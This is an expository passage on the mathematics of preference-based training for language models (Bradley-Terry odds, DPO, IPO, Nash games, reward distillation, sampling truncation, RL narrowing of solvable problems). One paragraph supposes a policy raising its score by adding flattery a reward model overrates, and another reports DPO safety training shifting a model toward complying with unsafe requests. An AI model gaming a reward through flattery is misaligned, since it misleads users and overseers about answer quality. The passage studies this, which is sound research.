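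In the earlier grey cat example, 60 people in 100 prefer "Smoky" and 40 prefer "Ash", so the Bradley-Terry odds are 1.5 to 1. Assume the policy can produce only these two names. If the reference policy produces them equally often and β is 1, the best policy produces "Ash" 40% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds in favor of "Smoky" rise to 1.5 to the power of 10, about 58 to 1, and "Ash" falls to 1.7%. If the reference policy instead produces "Smoky" nine times as often as "Ash", the best policy produces "Ash" 7% of the time at β = 1 and 0.2% at β = 0.1.

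Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the policy practically ignores minority preferences. They emphasise that this can happen even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. With no penalty, a 51% to 49% preference is enough to make the policy always give the majority's response.

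To see how uneven reference policies are, they had two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, each write two responses to every prompt in a dataset, then compared the probabilities of the two responses. In most pairs, one response had nearly all of the combined probability, while the reward model's win probabilities were spread much more evenly. They suggest that differences in length may explain why the models' probabilities were so uneven. If each token has a probability of about one half, a 50-token response is about a quadrillion times more likely than a 100-token response.

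This comparison is between two exact texts, so it may exaggerate how much of an opinion's probability is lost. A policy can recommend coffee in a huge number of wordings, and longer answers allow even more. Each wording may be very unlikely even when the total probability of recommending coffee is substantial. The calculation for the cat names doesn't have this problem, because each name stands for only one response.

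Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y|x) for each response. The average of this bonus is the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. They prove that, among terms that depend on the response only through its policy probability, this bonus is the only one that makes the best policy match the reward model, apart from additions that don't affect the solution. The policy probabilities then follow the Plackett-Luce formula. Replacing KL with another f-divergence doesn't produce this match.

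The bonus removes the reference policy from the objective, so the best policy has full support over every possible response, including those that the reference policy never writes. In the gift example, "flowers" gets nearly all the probability. With real language models, the set of possible responses is mostly gibberish, and the reward model's scores for gibberish are unreliable. OPT-1.3B trained this way produced unnatural text, with a perplexity of about 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step.)

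The practical version gives the entropy bonus only to responses whose reference probability is above a threshold, and applies the ordinary KL penalty at β = 1 to the rest. With a threshold of 0.1 in the gift example, the best policy answers "book" 88% of the time and "mug" 12%, the same split the Bradley-Terry formula gives for a two-point gap. "Brick" gets a probability of about 4 in 100 million, and "flowers" goes back to zero.

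Xiao and colleagues used KL divergence to measure the mismatch between the trained policy's odds and the reward model's odds, with zero meaning a perfect match. On Llama-2-7B, at their main setting, the divergence fell from 2.23 with standard RLHF to 1.57 with the new method, and the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens. On OPT-1.3B, the divergence fell from 1.16 to 0.68. The trained policies still remain far from the exact match that the theorem describes.

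### Preference games

A policy can also learn from win probabilities without any scores. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback, in which two policies answer the same prompt and each tries to maximise the probability that people prefer its response to the other's. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither could do better by changing alone. This works with any table of win probabilities, including those with cycles.

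Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, study the game without a KL penalty and assume that no pair is an exact tie. They prove that the equilibrium consists of a single response if and only if one response beats every other by a majority. In one of their examples, one of four responses beats the others with probabilities of 53%, 52% and 51%. The equilibrium policy always gives that response and never gives the other three, even though they win 47%, 48% and 49% of their comparisons with it.

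Under a Bradley-Terry model without ties, the response with the highest score has a more than 50% chance of being preferred to any other. The equilibrium policy therefore produces only that response, even though the model gives every other response a nonzero chance of being preferred.

When no response beats all the others, the equilibrium mixes several. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. In equilibrium, each policy produces A one sixth of the time, B one sixth of the time, and C two thirds of the time. C is the most common even though it never wins a comparison by a large margin, so these probabilities don't simply measure popularity. If we add a response D that loses to each of the others by 51% to 49%, the equilibrium never uses it, because D wins only 49% of the time against this mix, while A, B and C each win exactly half the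 time.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, describe the general rule that the equilibrium uses only responses in the Smith set, the smallest group whose members each beat everything outside it by a majority. Here that group is A, B and C. The rule also holds for many games whose payoff is a function of the win probability instead of the win probability itself.

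Liu and colleagues argue that mixed equilibria should be common. If each of a fixed number of labelers ranks the responses completely at random, the chance that one response beats all the others approaches zero as the number of responses grows. With three labelers, it shrinks roughly like one over the square root of the number of responses. But this assumes that people agree no more than chance would predict, even about gibberish. Real people agree on at least the worst responses, so a single winner may be much more common. Even a mixed equilibrium can exclude most of the responses, as it excludes D.

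Changing the payoff isn't a reliable way to match people's preferences. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff based on pairwise win probabilities can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a chosen target policy, even if the Bradley-Terry model holds. For example, if the payoff is the log-odds of winning, then under the Bradley-Terry model it equals the difference between the two players' scores. Each player then maximises its own expected score, which again leads to distribution collapse.

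A KL penalty restores the missing responses in these games too. If each player maximizes its win probability minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy, its best reply has the same form as before, with the response's average win probability against the opponent in place of the score. That average lies between zero and one, so no response's probability falls below exp(−1/β) times its reference probability. At β = 1, D would keep at least about 37% of the probability it had before training.

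## Training a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines reward modelling and policy training in one step. It uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, solved for the score, to treat any policy as the best policy for some set of scores. The term β log Z(x) in that formula is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one score from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss for a single comparison:

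loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

Here y_w is the response the labeler preferred, y_l is the one the labeler rejected, and σ is the logistic function. Each logarithm measures how much more or less likely a response has become since training began, and multiplying it by β gives the response's implied score. Applying σ to the difference between the two scores gives a win probability. Minus the logarithm of that probability is the penalty used to train ordinary reward models.

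Before training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every implied score is zero, every win probability is 50% and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose the reference policy writes the preferred response 2% of the time and the rejected one 1% of the time, and training changes these figures to 3% and 0.5%. The odds in favour of the preferred response have tripled, from 2 to 6. At β = 0.1, the score gap is 0.1 × log 3 ≈ 0.11, which gives a win probability of only 53%. To reach 90%, the odds would have to grow by a factor of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, compared with a factor of 9 at β = 1.

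The loss depends on the two policy probabilities only through their ratio. It is the same whether the policy writes the two responses 3% and 0.5% of the time or 0.003% and 0.0005% of the time. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that both responses can become less likely even when the ratio shifts toward the preferred one.

DPO and the two-stage method have the same best policy if some finite set of scores fits the comparisons best. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves this even for preferences that don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of penalties, DPO's derivation works if and only if the best policy always gives every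 response a nonzero probability. The KL penalty meets this condition if the scores are finite.

### When one response always wins

Azar and colleagues consider two responses, A and B, where everyone prefers A. The Bradley-Terry model can match a win probability of one only with an infinite score gap. Under the best policy, the odds of B against A are the reference odds times exp(−gap / β), where β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference policy. An infinite gap makes the exponential zero however large β is, so the policy never produces B. The penalty also weakens as preferences approach unanimity. At β = 1, a 99% preference multiplies the reference odds of A over B by 99, and a 99.99% preference multiplies them by 9,999.

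The objective rewards a policy for increasing the log-odds that its responses are preferred. Raising the probability of being preferred from 50% to 73% adds about one to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. The policy therefore gains about as much from the second increase as from the first, even though the second is a far smaller change in probability.

Unanimous labels have the same effect even if people disagree. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, warn against treating one rater's choice as a true preference of 100%. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, show that if each prompt has one pair with one label, the policies that minimise the DPO loss don't depend on the reference policy, whatever the value of β.

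Azar and colleagues tested the argument with three possible responses and one label for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. They trained a small policy for 18,000 steps and repeated the experiment ten times. The DPO policy ended up always giving the top response at every penalty strength they tried. In another experiment, they report that DPO drives a response with no wins to zero probability. The dataset printed for that experiment is probably incomplete, because it has no comparisons involving the third response, and without them the DPO loss wouldn't depend on that response.

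They argue that a separate reward model protects against this because regularisation and limited training leave it underfitted and keep its scores finite. Suppose A's score is 5 higher than B's when reward-model training ends. The best policy then divides the odds of B over A by about 148 at β = 1 and by about 1.6 at β = 10. B keeps a positive probability, which the developer can control through β.

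This protection depends on how reward models are trained in practice. A DPO run that stopped at an implied gap of 5 would change the odds between A and B by the same factor. But a reward model also gives every other response a finite score, which determines how likely the best policy is to produce that response. The DPO loss contains no such information about responses outside the dataset.

### Probability that leaves the data

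Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyse DPO on a whole dataset, assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate adjustable parameter for each response. Their Proposition 1 states that, for any positive β, any policy that minimises the DPO loss makes the winner of every pair infinitely more likely than the loser, relative to the reference policy.

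Their Corollary 1 describes these policies exactly, assuming that every response has a reference probability strictly between zero and one. The total probability of the losers must go to zero, and each winner must keep some positive probability. These are the only conditions, so the remaining probability can go to responses that never appeared in the data.

Suppose there are five possible responses, A to E. The data contain two comparisons, in which A beats B and C beats D. E was never compared. The reference policy gives each response a 20% probability, and β is 1.

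| Policy | A and C, each | B and D, each | E | Average DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.69 |
| Favours the winners | 49.45% | 0.05% | 1% | 0.001 |
| Favours E | 0.1% | 0.00001% | 99.8% | 0.0001 |

The last policy has the lowest loss, although it almost never gives either of the preferred responses. Its loss is lower because A and C are 10,000 times as likely as B and D, compared with about 1,000 times in the policy above it. We could make the loss as small as we like even while A and C became rarer, as long as the probabilities of B and D fell faster. Fisch and colleagues note that β can slow the approach to such a policy but can't change the end point.

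The corollary describes which policies have the lowest loss, but not which one training will find. In this example, each step of ordinary gradient descent raises the parameters for the winners, A and C, lowers those for B and D, and leaves E's unchanged, so A and C become more likely relative to E. With a separate parameter for each response, the policy that favours E is possible, but gradient descent doesn't tend to reach it.

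Pipano and colleagues give another reason why the DPO loss doesn't keep the probability of preferred responses from falling. They prove that the loss also follows from a different objective, in which the KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset scores at least as high as those in it, the best policy for that objective gives every response in the dataset, including the preferred ones, at most 37% of its reference probability. That policy can also give zero probability to responses outside the dataset. Both objectives lead to the same loss, so minimising it doesn't ensure that the policy solves the intended one.

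A dataset that covered every response would remove much of this freedom. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives conditions under which DPO has exactly one best policy. One of them is that every response has some chance of appearing in a comparison. No dataset for a language model could come close to covering every response.

### What shared weights change

Fisch and colleagues' assumption that pairs are disjoint is realistic for typical preference data, but their assumption that each response has separate parameters is not. A language model has billions of weights but far more possible responses, and changing the weights for one response changes the probabilities of others.

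Fisch and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that chooses each word independently and has one parameter per word. Suppose it writes four-word responses from a five-word vocabulary. The preferred response is "the cat sat happily" and the rejected one is "the cat sat sadly". The terms for the three shared words cancel in the DPO loss, so training only raises the parameter for "happily" and lowers the one for "sadly".

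If all five words start out equally likely, the preferred response has a probability of 0.16%. This rises to about 0.20% when the two parameters have moved by one point each. But when they have moved by five points each, "happily" is so likely that the preferred response's probability falls to about 3 in 10 million, and the policy writes "happily happily happily happily" 92% of the time. The preferred response is still 22,000 times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss is very low at β = 1. Fisch and colleagues prove that in this kind of model, an upper bound on the preferred response's probability falls throughout training.

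In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in real language models, which they call likelihood displacement. They trained three models on one prompt at a time, using preferred and rejected answers of one token each. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", its probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained most were other spellings of "yes", which is harmless.

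Razin and colleagues explain this using the vectors that a language model stores for its tokens. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" pushes its internal state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Whatever the two vectors have in common, such as a negative meaning, cancels. The remaining direction may align better with the "Yes" vector than with the "No" vector. For longer responses, they measure how similar the model's internal representations of the preferred and rejected texts are, and find that the most similar pairs contribute most to displacement.

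*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests that a preferred response's probability can also fall when the model trains on many pairs, because training on one pair can change the probabilities of responses in others. The paper reports that one training step on one pair raised the preferred response's probability and lowered the rejected one's. The step had almost no effect on unrelated responses, but it made responses with similar meanings more likely.

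DPO can make the best response less likely even with unlimited data and no pair on which everyone agrees. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses whose true scores are 2, 3 and 1. The policy starts with all three equally likely and has a single parameter, which can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. Suppose almost all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. DPO then makes the first more likely, to match its 73% win rate against the third. At β = 10, the probability of the second response, the best, falls from 33% to about 30%, and the policy's average score falls from 2 to about 1.97. This policy can't represent the preferences correctly, so the result depends on which pairs people compared.

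### Capping the odds

Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the log-odds in the objective with the win probability. The policy maximises its average probability of beating a response drawn from the comparison distribution, minus the usual KL penalty, weighted by β. Each response's average win probability lies between zero and one, so the best policy's odds between two responses can't differ from the reference policy's by more than a factor of exp(1/β).

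Suppose again that everyone prefers A to B, and that both the reference policy and the comparison distribution give each of them 50%. Half of A's comparisons are against itself, where its chance of winning is 50%, so its average win probability is 75% and B's is 25%. IPO's best policy gives A with probability σ(0.5/β), which is 51% at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. DPO's best policy always gives A. In the three-response experiment, the IPO policy also stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong.

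For a single labelled comparison, the IPO loss is proportional to

( log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) − 1/(2β) )².

The target is a difference of 1/(2β) between the two log-ratios, and the loss penalizes overshooting it as much as falling equally short. With DPO, a larger difference always lowers the loss. The target can still be very large. At β = 0.01 it is 50, and reaching it multiplies the odds by about 5 × 10^21.

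Fisch and colleagues identify a case where more evidence that one response is better than another makes IPO bring the two closer together. IPO aims for the same gap in log-probability between the two responses in every labelled pair. Suppose one label favours A over B, another favours B over C, and the reference policy makes all three equally likely. IPO can meet both targets, which makes the gap between A and C twice the target. If we add a label that favours A over C, IPO also tries to make that gap equal to the target, and the gap shrinks to about 1.33 times the target.

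IPO also limits only the ratio between responses' probabilities. If the data never include a third response, infinitely many policies can give the first two the same probability ratio but give the third different probabilities, as Azar and colleagues show in an appendix. Razin and colleagues repeated their one-token experiments with IPO and again saw the preferred answers lose probability. IPO prevents unanimous labels from forcing a probability of zero, but it doesn't stop probability from moving to responses outside the data.

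### Copying a reward model's gaps

Fisch and colleagues instead train a separate reward model on the comparisons. They then train the policy to minimize, for each pair of responses, the squared difference between the gap in the policy's implied scores and the gap in the reward model's scores. Policy training still uses a fixed set of responses, so it needs no reinforcement learning.

This method, called reward model distillation, doesn't require an infinite gap for any pair, because the reward model's scores are finite. The target can still be extreme, since a gap of 2 at β = 0.1 means multiplying the odds by exp(20), or about 485 million.

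Distillation provably recovers the best policy of the two-stage method if the training pairs cover every possible response. With fewer pairs, it has the same weakness as IPO, because matching reward gaps determines only the ratios between response probabilities. A second version therefore adds a forward KL penalty, which becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any response that has nonzero probability under the reference policy.

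To test these methods, the researchers trained policies to summarise Reddit posts. They used a reward model trained on human preferences to relabel all the pairs and later to score the results. This model tended to prefer longer summaries, but they chose training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. In sets where the longer summary won half the time or less, all the versions with distillation scored significantly better than both DPO and IPO, and the best results generally came from using five reward models trained on data with different length biases. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best.

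The advantage was small without this bias. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with a Gemini model as the judge, the five-model version beat the starting policy in 65.8% of comparisons, against 64.2% for DPO. In a direct comparison, the five-model version won 49.7% of the time and DPO won 46.9%. The version distilled from a single reward model tied with DPO at 48.2% each. These experiments measure the quality of the summaries and answers, so they don't show how often the policies gave a preferred response almost zero probability.

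### How far real training runs go

Most DPO runs stop long before they reach the policies in these theorems. Hu and colleagues point out that early stopping and weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, help explain why trained policies still reflect the reference policy. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's preference data and looked at pairs in which the reference policy gave the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, training had reversed this order in fewer than 10% of those pairs.

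The loss can fall a long way before the preferred response becomes more likely than the rejected one. If the reference policy makes the rejected response a million times as likely, the loss for that pair at β = 0.1 has to fall from 0.69 to about 0.22 before the order reverses. Chen and colleagues also tested Zephyr-7B-DPO, a publicly released model, and found that it gave the preferred response a higher probability in only 42% of pairs, whereas perfect optimisation would typically have achieved 99%. Preferred responses are often longer, which lowers their probabilities, but after adjusting for length the figure was still only 54%.

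Fisch and colleagues argue that the preferred response loses probability faster when the two responses in a pair are similar, so a developer who stops training early enough to limit that loss may undertrain on pairs that differ more.

Training for longer can make the policy much worse. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on comparisons of summaries, using β = 0.01. After one pass through the data, GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time. This fell to 45.0% after two passes and 34.7% after four. Of the preferred responses that lost probability during the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. The figure was only 35.57% for a smaller Qwen model trained on different data, so the decline isn't always this steady.

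They also tested replacing the KL penalty with one that is smallest when a response keeps its reference probability. Preferred responses still became less likely, but the drop was smaller, and only 4.21% of the early losers in the Llama run fell throughout. The new method avoided DPO's collapse, but its win rate after four passes was 51.0%, barely better than the original model and no better than DPO after one pass.

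The most extreme figures come from *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs for 1,000 passes. From the first pass to the last, the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, so a typical one became about 3 × 10^26 times less likely. The average for the rejected responses fell from −258.9 to −436.9, which made a typical one about 2 × 10^77 times less likely. All these probabilities are still above zero. Models that handle images as well as text can show the same pattern. In *ACPO* (2026), the preferred responses' implied scores rose at first under DPO but fell markedly after step 1,000.

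The lost probability has to go to other responses. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO moves probability away from almost every response and towards the one the model already considered most likely. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) compared trained models' replies with human replies to the same prompts. DPO moved a model's replies away from the human ones in all four settings if the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on human replies, but closer to them in three of the four if DPO was applied to the original model.

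A fall in the probability of one exact text may not matter if equally good wordings replace it, but Razin and colleagues give an example in which the replacements were harmful. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied with the requests. Removing the training pairs with the most similar internal representations prevented this and worked better than adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred responses.

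## How finite training and sampling shrink the set of responses seen in practice

As Wu and colleagues argued, an ordinary language model gives every permitted response a positive probability, whatever rewards it trains on. The softmax function calculates each token's probability from the network's raw outputs, which are finite numbers called logits:

probability of a token = exp(its logit) / (sum of exp(logit) over the vocabulary).

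This is the Plackett-Luce formula with logits in place of scores. Training changes the logits but keeps them finite, so the trained model has full support too.

For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 5, 2 and −10, the softmax gives probabilities of 95.3%, 4.7% and about 3 in 10 million. Operators often divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 0.6, the probabilities become 99.3%, 0.7% and about 1 in 70 billion, all still above zero.

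### What produces true zeros

The program that draws tokens from the model can exclude some of them. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.95 and a temperature of one, top-p sampling keeps only the first token in our example, because its probability alone is 95.3%. The second token, which would otherwise appear about once in 21 draws, is never drawn.

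The effect on whole responses is much larger, because a single excluded token makes a response impossible. If the excluded tokens have a combined probability of 1% at each step, a 500-token response drawn from the full distribution has only a 0.7% chance of containing none of them (0.99^500 ≈ 0.007). Truncation therefore rules out nearly all the exact responses the full distribution would produce, although close variants of them usually remain possible.

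A program can also set a token's logit to minus infinity, which makes the token's probability exactly zero. Developers do this to ban a word, as with "flowers" in the gift example, or to force the output into a fixed format. A length limit excludes every longer text.

Rounding can also produce zeros, at the same gaps as for win probabilities. In float16, a token's probability rounds to zero once its logit is about 17.3 below a dominant token's. The third token in our example is 15 below, so its probability stays above zero at a temperature of one. At a temperature of 0.6, the gap grows to 25 and the probability rounds to zero.

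A model can thus have full support during training but not in use. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, trained a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model at a temperature of one with no truncation, so the samples came from the distribution that the training formula assumes. They then set top-p to 0.95 for most of their tests.

### How many draws a rare response takes

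If a response has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent draws is 1 − (1 − p)^n. It takes 1/p draws on average to see it for the first time. A one-in-a-million response has a 63% chance of appearing within a million draws, but only a 1% chance within 10,000.

If a response doesn't appear in n draws, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n. In Wu and colleagues' example, 8,192 failures in a row put the probability below about 0.037%, or one in 2,700.

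The same number gives a workable definition of practical support. A response needs a probability of at least about 3/n to have a 95% chance of appearing in n draws, so with 8,192 draws the cut-off is again about one in 2,700. Few long texts have that high a probability of being reproduced word for word, so researchers usually group responses, for example by checking whether any correct solution to a problem appears.

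### Thirty nats away

Suppose that all the correct solutions to a problem have a combined probability of exp(−30) under the reference policy, or about one in 10 trillion. Researchers would say that these solutions are 30 nats away, where a nat is one unit of natural logarithm. Sampling would eventually find a correct solution because the reference policy has full support, but at 1,000 draws a second it would take about 340 years on average.

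A very low log probability is informative when it applies to an entire class of responses, but it is common for one exact wording. If each token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 74%, the whole answer has a log probability of about −30 nats.

Training can make such a class common. If β is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds in favor of a response by exp(30) when it scores 3 points higher than another. Real training can only reach that policy through the responses it samples, which is possible if the reward gives partial credit. Suppose an ideal answer has 30 features, and the reference policy includes each one independently with a probability of 37%. All 30 appear together about once in 10 trillion answers, but a typical answer has 11. If each feature adds to the reward, training can reinforce all of them from ordinary samples. Once each feature has a probability of 95%, the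 complete set appears in 21% of answers. If only the complete set earned a reward, a training run with 25,600 samples would have about a 2-in-a-billion chance of ever seeing it.

Training may also reach a high score in a different way from sampling. Suppose scores and real quality both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5. The highest-scoring of 1,000 samples will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in score and 1.6 in quality. Training could produce the same score by adding flattery that the reward model overrates, with no gain in quality. It could also strengthen whatever makes the answers good, so the example doesn't show that sampling is always safer.

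### When scores barely differ

A reward model can improve a policy only if it gives different scores to responses the policy is likely to write. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much these scores differ with the reward variance, which is half the average squared score gap between two responses drawn from the policy.

Suppose a policy writes an excellent response once in a million tries, and the reward model scores that response at 1 and every other response at −1. The excellent response has an 88% probability of being preferred to any other, but the reward variance is only about 0.000004 because the two responses in nearly every sampled pair have the same score.

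Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. With a softmax policy, a small variance makes the slope of the training objective small, and the proof shows that the slope can't grow quickly once training begins. For a simpler policy with a separate parameter for each response, they prove that a suitable reward model can keep the training time within a constant multiple of 1/p, where p is the starting probability of a sufficiently good response.

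The experiments used Bradley-Terry reward models to train a policy, the small open language model Pythia-2.8B. Another reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human judgement. Five reward models ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly, and their scores had variances from 0.31 to 0.63. A sixth, built from ArmoRM's scores, ranked every pair correctly, but its scores were close together, with a variance of 0.11. It improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. The less accurate models may lose this advantage with longer training, because the policy can learn to exploit their errors.

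### Learning from a small group of samples

Most research on how training narrows a policy uses rewards from automatic checks, such as comparison with a known answer or software tests, rather than from Bradley-Terry models. It is therefore evidence about policy probabilities, not about whether people would prefer a response. The models trained in these studies are also mostly small, so the results don't establish a limit on what current frontier systems can learn.

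A common algorithm in these studies, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of responses to each prompt. It raises the probability of responses whose reward is above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the algorithm learns nothing from it. The algorithm also doesn't directly reinforce correct responses outside the group.

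Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group changes the policy without including a particular kind of rare correct response. If μ is the probability of any correct response, τ is the probability of the rare kind and N is the group size, the chance is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

Suppose half of all responses are correct and 1% of all responses use an unusual correct method. The chance that a group contains both correct and incorrect responses, but none using the unusual method, is 49% for groups of two, 92% for groups of eight, 72% for groups of 32 and 0.6% for groups of 512. Groups of intermediate size are the most likely to reinforce only the common method, because very small groups often produce no update and very large groups usually include the unusual method. Reinforcing only the common method tends to make the unusual one less probable.

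Plyusov and colleagues also simulated a policy with 128,000 possible actions, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of correct actions rose at every group size, but with intermediate groups most of that probability ended up on a small subset of the correct actions. To counter this, they shrink the updates from groups that already contain many correct responses. With groups of eight, this raised the average share of mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, solved within 256 tries from 64.1% to 70.3%.

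The exact optimal policy under a KL penalty would not narrow in this way. Wu and colleagues show that when correct responses earn a reward of 1 and incorrect ones earn 0, this policy multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, which is never below one. If correct responses start with a combined probability of 1% and the penalty weight β is 0.2, the factor is about 60 and their combined probability rises to about 60%. Unusual correct methods therefore gain as much in proportion as common ones. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective keeps rare methods from disappearing.

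Adding a KL penalty doesn't guarantee that a real training run will behave like the exact solution. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried a weak penalty of 0.001. The model's first-try accuracy was similar to that of a run without the penalty, but it solved far fewer of the problems within 128 tries.

Because a model uses the same weights for every problem, training on some problems can also make correct solutions to others less likely. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) found this in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* by tracking correct solutions that the original model had written. Average accuracy kept rising, but after about 300 training steps the trained model solved a smaller share of problems within 256 tries than the original had. They raised this share by training on problems where correct solutions were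 unlikely, while also preserving earlier behaviour.

A word can stay rare throughout training even though its probability is never zero. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tracks "wait", which many reasoning models write when they reconsider a step. The word didn't appear in 424,454 tokens sampled from Qwen2.5-32B. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 10.8% to 91.4%, but "wait" still appeared only 4 times in 2,379,766 tokens. If we treat the tokens as independent, the first sample puts the original rate below about 7 per million, and the later rate is about 1.7 per million, so we can't tell whether training changed it. Similar training raised the rate in an Olmo model from about 5 to nearly 13 per thousand tokens.

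### Counting the questions a model can answer

Wu and colleagues define a model's empirical support as the set of questions for which it produces at least one verified success within a stated number of tries. They compared models before and after training, giving each model 4,096 or 8,192 tries per question for most mathematics questions and 1,024 or 2,048 for most other subjects. The table gives the number of questions in each category.

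| Trained model | Both models succeed | Only the trained model succeeds | Only the original succeeds | Neither succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Some of these gains and losses are luck. If both models have a one-in-8,192 chance of solving a question on each try, there is a 23% chance that only the trained model succeeds within 8,192 tries, and the same chance that only the original does. Luck therefore produces about as many gains as losses. It could easily explain the Phi model's 16 gains and 23 losses, but not ProRL's 48 gains and 175 losses.

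Training helped mostly on questions that both models could solve. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL's first-try accuracy was 96%, compared with 12% for the original model, but both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 tries. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL's first-try accuracy was 28%, compared with 4% for the original, but with 1,024 tries the original solved 40% of the questions and ProRL 30%.

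Yue and colleagues had earlier found the same reversal in mathematics, coding and problems involving images. On one mathematics benchmark, the share of problems that a 32-billion-parameter model solved within 128 tries was about 9 percentage points higher before training than after. Full support alone is not evidence of ability because, as they also point out, even tokens drawn uniformly at random would spell out a correct solution given an astronomical number of tries.

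With enough tries, a model can also reach the right answer by guessing. Answers in AIME, a mathematics competition used in both papers, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly would find a given answer within 8,192 tries more than 99.9% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for AIME problems that the original model solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid solution for five of the six unambiguous cases. The original models also overtook the trained ones on coding tests, which are much harder to pass by luck.

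Both teams sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95, so truncation may have excluded some missing solutions that were possible under the full distribution. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the original's, it solved slightly more problems, but still fewer than the original did with many tries.

### When training extends reach

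In a few tasks, ProRL solved more problems than the original model however many tries they were allowed. On graph-colouring puzzles with 20 vertices, the original model solved none on the first try and 90% within 4,096 tries, while ProRL solved 88% on the first try and all of them within eight tries. On boxnet, a planning task, ProRL solved 49% of the problems within 16,384 tries and the original model solved 35%. Wu and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the model to combine steps it could already do separately, or to give answers in the required format more reliably.

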